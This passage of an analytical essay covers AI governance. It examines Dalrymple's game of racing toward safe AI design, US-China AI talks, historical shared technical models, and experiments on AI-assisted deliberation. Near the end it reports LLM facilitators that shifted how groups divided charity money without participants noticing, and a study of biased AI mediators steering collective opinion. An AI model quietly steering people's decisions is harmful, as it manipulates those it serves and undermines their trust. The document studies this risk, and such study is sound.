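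The assumption that matters most for joint negotiation is that the loser gets at least 99% of the winner's utility when safe design wins. Dalrymple justifies this by saying that safe design, as he defines it, would be "multilateralist". The game itself doesn't produce this result, so the stakeholders would have to secure it through the specification and the bargaining step.

To test the assumption, let s be the loser's share. In a simplified version, mainstream AI has a 50% accident risk, safe design has none, and a lone defector always wins. Cooperation is then an equilibrium only if:

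0.663 × (1 + s)/2 ≥ 0.5, so s ≥ 51%

With Dalrymple's full parameters, the threshold is about 49%. The exact figure of 99% is therefore unnecessary, but lower shares make an agreement more fragile, because each side needs more confidence in the other before safe design becomes its better choice:

| Loser's share | Both safe | Mainstream alone | Confidence needed that the rival chooses safe design |
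|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 86% |
| 49% | 0.49 | 0.49 | Almost 100% |

These thresholds assume that both players have an even chance of winning the safe race. A country that knows it is behind will look only at the loser's share. If it defects and wins, it gets a gamble worth 0.5. If it defects and loses, the safe winner still gives it the share it would have had anyway. It therefore has nothing to lose by trying, and will defect unless:

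0.994 × 0.663 × s ≥ 0.5, so s ≥ 76%

This holds however small its chance of winning. The coalition could lower the threshold by giving defectors nothing. A country with a 30% chance of winning as a defector would then cooperate for a share of only 23%, though one with a 95% chance would still need 72%. But the coalition would have to be willing to exclude a rival after beating it, which fits poorly with a multilateralist design.

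The model also assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing. The winner gets 0.66 and the loser 0.65, and the winner would get no more if the loser got nothing. This assumption is reasonable for protection against pandemics, which one country can enjoy without taking it from another. It is much less reasonable for military superiority or control of a disputed strait. If the two countries had to divide the benefits equally, each would need to value its half at least 76% as much as having everything. A government might well value half that highly if the benefit were wealth, since the second trillion is usually worth less than the first, but probably not if it were military power over its rival.

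Fearon's commitment problem applies to the loser's share too. The 99% is a fixed number in the game, so the model can't show whether the winner would honour it.

### What each side has to believe

With the other parameters unchanged, cooperation is an equilibrium only if mainstream AI has an accident risk above about 34%. A government certain that its own engineers can keep that risk at 10% will see a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dalrymple sets the risk at 50%, but he doesn't derive this number from evidence about AI. He calls it "minimally confident" because its largest possible error is smaller than that of any other probability. He applies this reasoning only to mainstream AI, and he gives no derivation for the 0.6% risk of safe design. That number matters less, because cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the risk of safe design is below about 24%.

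The discount rate changes the result considerably. Dalrymple based his on the US federal funds rate to reflect how large investors value time. At 10% a year, α falls to 49% and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 1%, a rate for the distant future that he uses in a sensitivity analysis, safe design keeps about 92% of mainstream value, and an accident risk of around 9% is enough for cooperation. A finance ministry and a planning agency in the same government could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different discount rates.

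Even when both sides accept all of Dalrymple's numbers, each should choose safe design only if it is at least 57% confident that the other will too, so a player that considers the two choices equally likely should choose mainstream. Hostility raises this threshold substantially only if defeat is bad enough. If the loser to a mainstream winner gets nothing instead of 10%, the threshold rises only to 59%. But it is 75% for a government that thinks defeat is as much worse than an accident as victory is better. Dalrymple's model excludes such a government because he assumes that losing is always better than an accident.

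The game leaves out observation, which could give a country confidence that its rival will join. If one country could visibly and irreversibly commit to safe design first, the other would do best to follow, since its payoff would be 0.66 rather than 0.51. This works only if the second country can check the commitment and the first can't secretly keep a mainstream project running.

The game helps identify which beliefs an agreement requires, and it gives negotiators specific things to argue about, such as the accident risk and the loser's share. It provides no evidence that any state holds those beliefs. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies build most of the systems and may have different payoffs. The game no longer appears in Ammann's 2026 thesis.

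### What the United States and China discuss

Washington and Beijing, the most obvious pair of players, have begun to discuss AI risks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, schedule another exchange for November, and provide for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans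 involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. These talks suggest that both governments regard AI accidents as a shared problem, and an incident channel could help each judge the other's intentions. But the announced measures don't commit either country to safe design or guarantee anything to whoever loses the race. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls, which are largely about who will win that race, as unresolved.

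## Historical record: models and standards that distrustful states accepted or rejected

Rival governments have never written a world model of the kind Dalrymple describes, but for decades they have argued over computer models and technical standards that affect them all. Opposing blocs accepted a model of deep-sea mining in the late 1970s, and European governments later relied on a model of acid rain that scientists from East and West had built together. A joint study of a dam on the Nile stalled because Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan could not agree on its first report. An international standards committee rejected two ciphers from an American spy agency.

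### The deep-seabed mining model

In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to extract nickel, copper and cobalt from nodules on the deep ocean floor. Delegates to the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea had to settle what a company would pay to a new International Seabed Authority. Developing countries expected large profits and asked for high payments, while the industrialised countries whose companies would do the mining expected thin profits and offered little. By early 1978, the negotiating group under Tommy Koh of Singapore had learned a great deal about mining, but it had no way to compare proposals and was close to stalemate. Lance Antrim, who helped build a model of deep-sea mining, describes the negotiations in a chapter of *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart, 1985).

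That spring a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a simulation of a complete mining project, from exploration to metal processing. Nobody had ever built such a mine. The team therefore broke it into parts that resembled existing equipment in offshore oil, shipping and mineral processing, and scaled the known costs. For each year, the program subtracted costs, taxes and payments to the Authority from revenue. It then looked for the rate of return r at which the discounted yearly sums cancel out:

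sum over all years t of (net cash flow in year t) / (1 + r)^t = 0

A project that costs 100 now and brings in 120 a year later has a return of 20%. If the Authority takes 5 of the 120, the return falls to 15%. Users generally preferred this measure to one that needs a fixed discount rate, because some observers feared that people would treat the chosen rate as the definition of a fair profit.

The model's origins were far from neutral. It began in a graduate thesis, with hand calculations that each took more than a day. A US agency then paid for a computer version to help the government plan rules for American mining companies. One member of the team moved to the US Commerce Department, and the American delegation used the model in its own analysis before the rest of the conference received it.

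The MIT team won acceptance for its model mainly by inviting criticism. It sent a draft to outside experts in 1977, had industry specialists criticise it at a workshop, and published the assumptions in detail. Later, a group of church organisations hosted a Saturday workshop for delegates away from the UN grounds, so that attending would not look like approval. Representatives of the European mining industry criticised the model there. According to Antrim, their complaints and the team's answers helped persuade developing countries that the model was not biased against them. Jens Evensen of Norway, whom those countries respected, then asked MIT to test his own proposal and said he would revise it based on the results.

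Delegates could enter their own metal prices and costs instead of accepting MIT's forecasts. Members of the MIT team who had joined the US delegation ran a compact version of the model on an Apple II for anyone who wanted to test a proposal. Koh's staff tested scores of possible compromises this way, and the US delegation had agreed beforehand that only Koh's group would see those results. A government could hardly have explored concessions if its rival had seen every trial.

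The 1979 compromise included a royalty of 2%, later 4%, and a share of mining profits. The profit share rose in steps from 35% to 50%, and from 40% to 70% once the company had recovered its investment. In MIT's six test scenarios, a project paid the Authority between $258 million and $1,964 million over its lifetime. In the most profitable scenario, the payments reduced the return from 26.6% to 23.9%.

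Because payments rose with profits, both blocs could sign without giving up their forecasts. The bloc that expected rich mines thought it would receive large payments, while the bloc that expected poor mines thought it would make small ones. This resembles the implicit bets in Critch's theorem, but it is safer because the losing side has earned more than it expected and can afford to pay.

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, adds that an independent and credible model lets adversaries leave an entrenched position without appearing to concede to each other. He also warns that models may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash. Some delegates disliked the use of models. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's seabed committee, complained that models built on fictitious data had turned negotiators into "mere spectators" of a contest among experts.

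The financial terms survived the remaining three years of talks, and the United States didn't ask to change them when it reviewed the draft treaty. It rejected the treaty anyway (Sebenius, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, 1984). A later revision of the treaty replaced the agreed rates with only a requirement that royalties be fair to both sides and similar to those for mining on land, according to *Faulty Repairs*, a critique of the revision. Decades later, the Authority was still working on its rules. At its March 2025 meeting, many members objected to a mining company's decision to turn to US law instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025*.

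The case is evidence about sharing a model, which is easier than writing one together. MIT's J. D. Nyhart, who led the project, later preferred joint construction. In *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) argue that negotiators who build a simple model themselves expose unrealistic private assumptions and understand each other's arguments better. They wanted to avoid a "battle of the print-out", in which each side uses its own computer model to persuade or bully the other. But they present these claims as hypotheses, and delegates at the conference received the successful model ready-made.

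### RAINS and the sulphur protocol

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, was a more promising source of models from the start. Brooks and McDonald (1997) trace it to 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security aide, to explore a joint institute with the Soviet Union, American allies and Eastern Europe. Johnson wanted it partly as a bridge between the blocs. *The RAINS Model of Acidification* (Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk, 1990) describes how scientists from both sides began work there in 1983 on a model of acid rain, the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model (RAINS).

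Eglė Rindzevičiūtė explains its structure in *Acid Rain*, a chapter of her history of the institute, *The Power of Systems* (2016). One block of the model covers the production of pollution, another its movement through the atmosphere, and another the damage to nature. A policymaker could choose a country's energy path and pollution controls and see the consequences. In simplified form, the atmospheric block is a sum:

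sulphur landing on area j = sum over countries i of (share of i's emissions that reaches j) × (emissions of i)

The model could also start from a limit on the sulphur landing in each area and calculate the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it. Suppose a forest receives 30% of country A's sulphur and 10% of country B's, and 30,000 tonnes less must land on it. A alone would have to cut 100,000 tonnes, which at €1,000 a tonne costs €100 million. B alone would have to cut 300,000 tonnes, but at €250 a tonne this costs only €75 million. The cheapest plan is therefore for B to make the cuts, although each tonne from A does three times as much damage to the forest. The calculation doesn't settle the political question of whether A should help B pay.

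Governments reached a first agreement against acid rain in 1985 without an integrated model, as *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes. The agreement set a flat rate, a cut of at least 30% for every party. For the Second Sulphur Protocol of 1994, negotiators used RAINS extensively in its cost-minimising mode, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* adds that they adopted cost-effectiveness as the guiding principle for dividing the cuts among countries.

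The Soviet Union supplied only part of the data needed for a full account. A British minister's table of sulphur dioxide emissions for 1983, in Hansard (1986), lists 12 million tonnes for the USSR. The figure covers only the part of the country inside the European monitoring grid, so the minister couldn't calculate Soviet emissions per person. The 1985 protocol suited such a partner because it let a state cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders, so the Soviet Union could take part without accounting for much of its industry.

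That omission did limited harm, because the neighbours mainly cared about the sulphur that reached them. The monitoring programme also produced its own data, which could be compared with the national reports. Simple arithmetic can catch some mistakes. The digitised table in Hansard gives East Germany 40 million tonnes in total and 239 kilograms per person. East Germany had about 16.7 million inhabitants, so the total should be 4.0 million tonnes, and the decimal point was dropped.

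Many people could inspect RAINS. In the late 1990s, IIASA's *The RAINS Model* reported some 900 copies held by governments, companies, universities and environmental groups in more than 50 countries. But most claims about the model's influence come from IIASA, which built it, and the timing makes the case weaker evidence of what hostile states will accept. The two blocs built the model together during the Cold War, but they did not use it for the binding commitment they made in that period. Governments signed the protocol that relied on RAINS more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The political change had also made the old energy forecasts for Eastern Europe useless, so the modellers had to replace them.

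### The Nile dam studies

In 2011, Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, upstream of Sudan and Egypt. Ethiopia wanted electricity, while Egypt feared that the dam would drastically reduce its water and threaten its national security, according to International Crisis Group's *Bridging the Gap* (2019). An international panel of experts examined the design and recommended further work in May 2013, including studies of the river's flow and the dam's economic effects, according to Water Politics' *Egyptian Perspective on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam Negotiations*.

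At a meeting in Khartoum in December 2015, the three governments then jointly chose two outside engineering firms, BRL and Artelia of France, as one would advise distrustful parties to do (*French companies tapped to study Nile dam project*, 2015). The firms produced an inception report, which sets out how a study will proceed. In November 2017, the countries' water ministers failed to agree on the report and the talks collapsed, with Egypt on one side and Sudan and Ethiopia on the other, according to ENR's *Tripartite Talks on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam Collapse*. The ministers issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

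A central difficulty was choosing the baseline. Engineers estimate a dam's effects by comparing the river with and without it, so they need to know how much water each country would use if the dam weren't there. In Egypt and Sudan, "current use" rests on a 1959 agreement in which the two countries divided the river's flow between themselves and left nothing for Ethiopia. Critics of this baseline argue that any study built on current use adopts the 1959 division by default. A baseline that excluded the 1959 division would treat water that Egypt regards as its own as still open to negotiation.

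The baseline plays the part of the disagreement point in a bargain, since both determine what counts as a gain or a loss. Suppose an upstream and a downstream country can get a total value of 100 from running a dam together, and they divide it by Nash's rule. One baseline credits the downstream country with 60 and the upstream country with 20. The other credits them with 50 and 30. The downstream country's share is then:

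first baseline: (100 + 60 − 20) / 2 = 70

second baseline: (100 + 50 − 30) / 2 = 60

Changing the baseline has moved 10 units from one country to the other, although the river, the dam and the weather are the same. A government that accepted the wrong baseline as a technicality would have conceded part of what was at stake before negotiations started.

The analogy isn't exact, because a study's baseline is a claim about what each side is entitled to, while the actual alternative to an agreement was for Ethiopia to finish the dam and fill it on its own terms. That alternative improved for Ethiopia with every year of construction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The GERD Dispute* (2025) dates the reservoir's final filling to September 2024. Parashar's *Nile River Politics and Climate Change* (2025) describes the talks as still deadlocked after Ethiopia had inaugurated the dam. Requiring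 a joint study first can therefore favour a side that keeps building while the experts disagree.

More data would not have ended this dispute, because measurements can narrow a credal set for rainfall but can't establish who owns the water. The countries could have asked the firms to report only physical results, such as the level of Egypt's reservoir under each filling plan, or to run the study with both baselines. Crisis Group proposed a similar approach to the negotiations, in which the countries would first agree on terms for filling Ethiopia's reservoir and later reach a wider agreement on sharing the river. But the filling terms were supposed to do no harm downstream, and measuring harm also requires a baseline.

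Dalrymple's plan has the same problem in at least one place. He proposes a penalty for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, so somebody has to describe that course. A rising power would presumably describe a future in which it overtakes its rival, and the rival would describe a different one. Modellers would be taking a side if they wrote either version into the world model as a forecast.

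### The Simon and Speck ciphers

In 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. The NSA wanted a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart to adopt them as a standard. National standards bodies vote on such proposals. The rules call for consensus and, when consensus is in doubt, require at least two-thirds approval.

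The NSA's reputation was already damaged. In 2005 ISO had standardised Dual EC, an NSA-designed method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, cryptographers who took part in the committee's work, state in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that Dual EC contained a backdoor. Edward Snowden later leaked budget documents seeking money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", according to a Reuters passage that Schneier quotes in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*. Ashur and Luykx report that an NSA expert at a 2015 meeting called Dual EC the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and thought it was time to move on.

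The delegates, like everyone else, could inspect every line of the new ciphers. Academic researchers spent years attacking them, and nobody broke a full version. But the reviewers couldn't rule out that the NSA knew of a weakness no outsider had found. They asked for a design rationale, which explains what attacks the designers considered and why they chose a given level of protection. The NSA's representatives first answered that providing one wasn't their job, and they published one only in 2017, four years after the ciphers. Critics found that it mostly cited the work of outside researchers.

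It also raised a new doubt. The designers claimed that every version kept a safety margin of over 25% beyond the best attacks, but when experts combined the document's figures, they got at most 18.2% for any version of Speck and less than 25% for several versions of Simon. The designers replied that one of their figures had been much too pessimistic, and they halved it. They refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others.

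| Ballot | Approve | Disapprove | Approval without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Autumn 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the threshold, but the objections continued, so the committee held a third. In April 2018, countries meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstentions. The committee added that the decision reflected insufficient confidence in the ciphers and was not a judgement on their security.

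In the first consultation, Russia supported the American ciphers while Germany and Norway objected, so the votes did not follow alliances. Reuters' *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down* describes how friendly delegations resisted and quotes the NSA's reply, "We firmly believe they are secure." Ashur said that Russian and Chinese agencies, which had proposed their own algorithms, were much more cooperative in addressing concerns. Bitdefender, a security company, quotes him as saying, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." These experts apparently cared more about past conduct and willingness to answer questions than about which bloc a proposal came from.

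The NSA also controlled the procedure, because two of the ciphers' designers served as editors of the project. A later consultation dropped the question of whether the ciphers should become a standard, and the editors dismissed security concerns, saying that the decision to proceed had already been made. Ashur and Luykx opposed the proposal, so this is one side's account. It still illustrates how much power the operator of an agenda-setting system would have over a jointly written model.

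The ISO committee rejected two NSA ciphers on suspicion that they contained backdoors, though the ciphers may have been sound. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, wrote that he doubted they contained backdoors, but nobody outside the NSA could settle the question.

### Planted errors in a shared world model

A world model has far more places to hide a flaw than a cipher whose full description takes up a few pages. Suppose country A's engineers write the section on a power station and treat the failures of two safety systems as independent, though they know that a single faulty part can disable both. Each system fails with a probability of 10%, so the model gives a joint failure a probability of 1%. If that part causes every failure, the true probability is 10%. A policy that must keep the risk of a joint failure below 2% would pass with a valid certificate, and only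 A would know that the shared part made it unsafe.

The version history would show who wrote the section but not why they assumed independence. Engineers routinely make that assumption, often because they have no better information, so A could call the planted error an honest simplification, and reviewers could miss it.

Some rough arithmetic shows what review can achieve. Say each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing such an error. Three independent reviewers would then catch it with a probability of:

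1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If A plants ten errors, the probability that reviewers miss at least one is about 98%. But they are also almost certain to find at least one, so if A fears exposure, it will plant very few. The risk of exposure deters A only if others can tell sabotage from carelessness. The calculation also overstates the reviewers' chances, because they may share a textbook and therefore a blind spot. A could also test its errors on its own experts and AI reviewers, and submit only those that nobody noticed.

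Separate models are a stronger defence. If every policy has to pass in both A's model and B's, an optimistic error in A's can't get a dangerous policy approved unless B has copied that section or deferred to A's experts on it. Dalrymple's system records such deference, so B can at least see where it is exposed. B should defer only where it could detect a false statement independently, for instance with its own meters on a shared power line. B then needs enough expertise to write the rest itself. Poorer countries may lack that expertise and would need help from somebody they trust more than A.

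The committee's demand for reasons is useful against exaggerated risks, which A could use to block policies. A party that proposes a number could have to explain where it came from, and reviewers could treat a refusal as grounds for leaving the number out. The ISO experts did roughly this. But a government that wants to obstruct the work could abuse the rule by asking for endless explanations, especially of things it knows the other side must keep secret.

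Models can sometimes be compared even when one of them is secret. In a study for the International Seabed Authority (2022), a team at MIT compared its model of seabed mining with others, including a German government model that it could not inspect. German officials gave the team a report, filled in a data request and answered its questions. Two rivals could exchange the results of their secret models in a similar way, since the bargaining solver needs only each party's scores. But they would have no protection against false scores, so a dishonest state would have good reason to prefer this arrangement.

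### The conditions for acceptance

| | Seabed model | RAINS | Nile studies | Simon and Speck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | University team with US government funding | Institute with Eastern and Western members | Outside firms chosen by all three states | US intelligence agency |
| Scope | Costs and payments of one industry | Air pollution | One dam | Two cipher families |
| What people could observe | Costs of similar equipment, but no actual mine | Emissions and deposited sulphur | River flow, but not entitlements | The full design, but not undiscovered weaknesses |
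| Important secrets | Some company data | Parts of the Soviet data | Not the main dispute | What the NSA knew about attacks |
| Outcome | Agreed terms, in a treaty the US rejected | Used for the 1994 protocol | Talks collapsed | Rejected |

Neutral authorship helped RAINS, but the Nile studies failed despite having it, and the seabed model succeeded without it. All four projects had a narrow scope, so scope alone can't explain which ones succeeded. A more plausible explanation is that the seabed model and RAINS let each side test its own proposals before anyone had settled who would pay, while the Nile study required an answer to the central political question at the outset.

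With four selected cases, we can't estimate a success rate or separate the effects of the conditions. Builders also tend to write histories of successful models, while a model that delegates quietly ignored may leave no record. No government in these cases was deciding whether to trust a model with its survival.

The conditions hold only partly for weapons. States can count missile silos and large factories from space, but they cannot determine a warhead's reliability or a submarine's position that way. Most people who know these things work for one of the governments, so neutral experts would have to rely on what the governments tell them. A narrow model, such as one of the number of launchers, might be feasible. A model that could predict who would win a war would be valuable intelligence, because each side could search it for the other's weak points.

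The partial Soviet data suggest a way to limit what a state has to reveal. The parties could model what crosses a border in detail and what happens inside each country only vaguely. For example, a country could say only that its interceptors stop between 20% and 90% of incoming missiles. But with a range that wide, there may be no useful policy that passes verification, so keeping secrets limits how well the policy can perform.

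Cyberattack is harder still, because a secret flaw in a rival's software is valuable only until the rival learns of it and repairs it. A state that entered its best attacks into a shared model would be giving them up. The other side can't count them from outside, much as the ISO delegates could examine everything except what the NSA knew. Rivals could still agree on a narrower model of defence. They might assume that an attacker can take over any single control room, without specifying how, and require that the hospitals keep their power anyway. Neutral engineers could write much of this model, though a detailed map of what depends on what would also help an attacker choose targets.

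AI research combines commercial secrets with military ones. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, but a better training method may exist only in a few files and in its inventors' heads. Those inventors mostly work for the companies whose progress the model would describe. The forecasts would also become outdated quickly. The RAINS team had to replace its Eastern European projections after a political revolution. A model of AI research might need a comparable revision after a single unexpected discovery, and the side that made the discovery would have a reason to keep it secret.

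## Experiments on reaching agreed rules with AI help

In the seabed and acid rain talks, people drafted the compromises themselves. Dalrymple would give part of this work to AI elicitors. Several research groups have tried using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for similar tasks. Most participants in these experiments were ordinary citizens, and the results were mostly short texts.

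### One statement for a whole group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which involved more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom. The team at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

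Each member first writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then uses these predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The members rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism to write new versions. The process is close to Dalrymple's bargaining solver, but uses predicted rankings instead of calculated values. A later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election.

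In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this is weak evidence about how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the percentage of members on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group. The score didn't rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

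The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In another test, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five of them. For example, support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions did not move on Brexit, which was probably the closest of the nine to a dispute between hostile camps.

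Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never treated consensus as the purpose of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the voting rule already contain a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández's objection matters more to two governments, because they need a text to sign and each would want to know who trained the model that predicts its preferences.

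Developers can also train an AI system on an agreed text. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on principles that had wide support. The project followed the OAA's order of steps more closely than the Habermas Machine did, since people settled the rules before the training. But the rules were English sentences that the model had to interpret, so nobody could prove that it obeyed them.

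### Several statements in proportion

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) represent a group's different views with a short list of statements instead of a single agreed text. A language model writes the statements, and the list reflects each view in proportion to its support. With n people and k statements, each statement stands for about n/k people. The method guarantees that if at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them is matched with a statement that he or she rates that highly.

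In a trial on abortion policy, the method produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans, so this protection applied to any 20 of them with sufficiently similar views. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

The proof assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop these assumptions and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total length of the list. On existing collections of drug reviews and opinions about city improvements, their version did better than four simpler methods.

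Like Dalrymple, they combine an unreliable AI with a mathematical proof. But a program can't check a prediction of what a person wants the way it can check a proof certificate, so this guarantee is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

Proportionality also makes the method better suited to consulting people within one country than to bargaining between two. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, and a fair list gives the majority view nine-tenths of the space. A small country would be unlikely to accept such a list if its neighbour had nine times its population. But each government could use the method at home to find out which requirements its citizens care about, and then bargain as an equal.

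### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant case, a wartime process that ran from April to July 2024 with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. All the participants worked for peace in civil society. About 100 people took part in separate rounds for each group, and about 120 joined the final joint round.

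In each round, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. Software then looked for answers with support in every group, partly by scoring each one by its lowest level of agreement:

score of a statement = the smallest share of any group that agrees with it

If 95% of one group and 60% of another agree with a statement, it scores 60%, regardless of the size of each group. A language model condensed the best answers into a few clear statements. Experts from both sides reviewed them, and everyone voted on the final wording without further AI involvement. The model cut the drafting, which can take months, to a few hours.

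The joint round produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Another five statements addressed the region's residents. The least popular of these, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had at least 84% support in every group.

These figures are not a success rate, because the participants were volunteers who already wanted peace, there was no comparison group, and the organisers deliberately published only a selection of the results. Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on vague or harmless statements than on specific ones, so searching for agreement alone favours texts too general to serve as a peace agreement.

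Rival states may find the organisers' preparation for the joint round more useful than the percentages. The organisers asked each group which lines it would not cross and which the other side must not cross. The Palestinians' main red lines for the Israelis included "call for forced displacement", and Israeli participants had separately named talk of deporting Palestinians as a line they would not cross. An elicitor could collect the boundaries for Dalrymple's specification from each government in the same way before the two sides met.

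One dispute was over what counts as "justifying" the attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli participants had named justifying it as a red line, and others feared that this would forbid any discussion of its causes. The facilitators settled on defining "justifying" the attack as claiming that it was morally right, and "explaining" it as analysing what caused it. An elicitor would have to find many such distinctions, because people using a formal language must choose between meanings that an ordinary sentence leaves open.

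*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) comes a little closer to a formal specification. It uses survey data from Israelis and Palestinians and builds each possible agreement from eight yes-or-no clauses on matters such as settlements, prisoners and Jerusalem, giving 2⁸ = 256 packages that a computer can compare. The clauses are still vague. For example, "proportionality on water rights" leaves open how much water each side gets.

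### Facilitators that shift the outcome

A helpful AI can influence a decision without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real money ($7,200 in total) among charities. Of the 879 participants, 675 took part in a comparison of two AI facilitators with discussion without AI. One facilitator mainly summarised, and the other asked questions, for example when a group agreed without giving reasons.

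Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed almost completely anyway. But both changed how the money was divided among charities. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The facilitators apparently did this by repeating participants' suggestions, which turned unusual proposals into reference points for everybody else. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but chance is unlikely to explain two shifts this large, even allowing for the number of charities they compared.

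Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and often said they were more inclusive, but the transcripts show that people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. Two governments therefore couldn't judge an elicitor's neutrality by asking their delegates whether they felt fairly treated.

Small shifts could also add up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) mathematically models a biased AI that rewrites what people tell each other, and shows the bias growing as they keep exchanging opinions. Rivals could test for this by running the same negotiation with elicitors from different developers and comparing the drafts. If the drafts differed in a consistent direction, at least one elicitor would be biasing the result.

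### AI systems that speak for the parties

Governments might go further and let AI systems deliberate in their place. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores how to train agents for this. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put this into practice on a public website. Each user's agent learns the user's views in an interview, submits opinions, drafts joint statements and ranks other agents' drafts.

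Opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview on the topic were more alike than those written after one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents from outside the platform, which probably ran on a wider range of models, were just as uniform. If two governments used similar models, their delegates might agree because of that similarity, and the governments would discover later that they themselves disagreed.

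Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Officials would have more reason to check, but they would have far more to read if an elicitor asked them about thousands of trajectories.

Low and colleagues also compared ways of writing the joint statement in ten discussions, with two AI judges scoring the results. The drafts that won the agents' vote scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, while drafts from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found that the specific drafts represented only 26% of the agents better than an ordinary summary did, while the other put the figure at 87%, so it is unclear how much agreement is lost by making the text more specific. No human participants rated the drafts.

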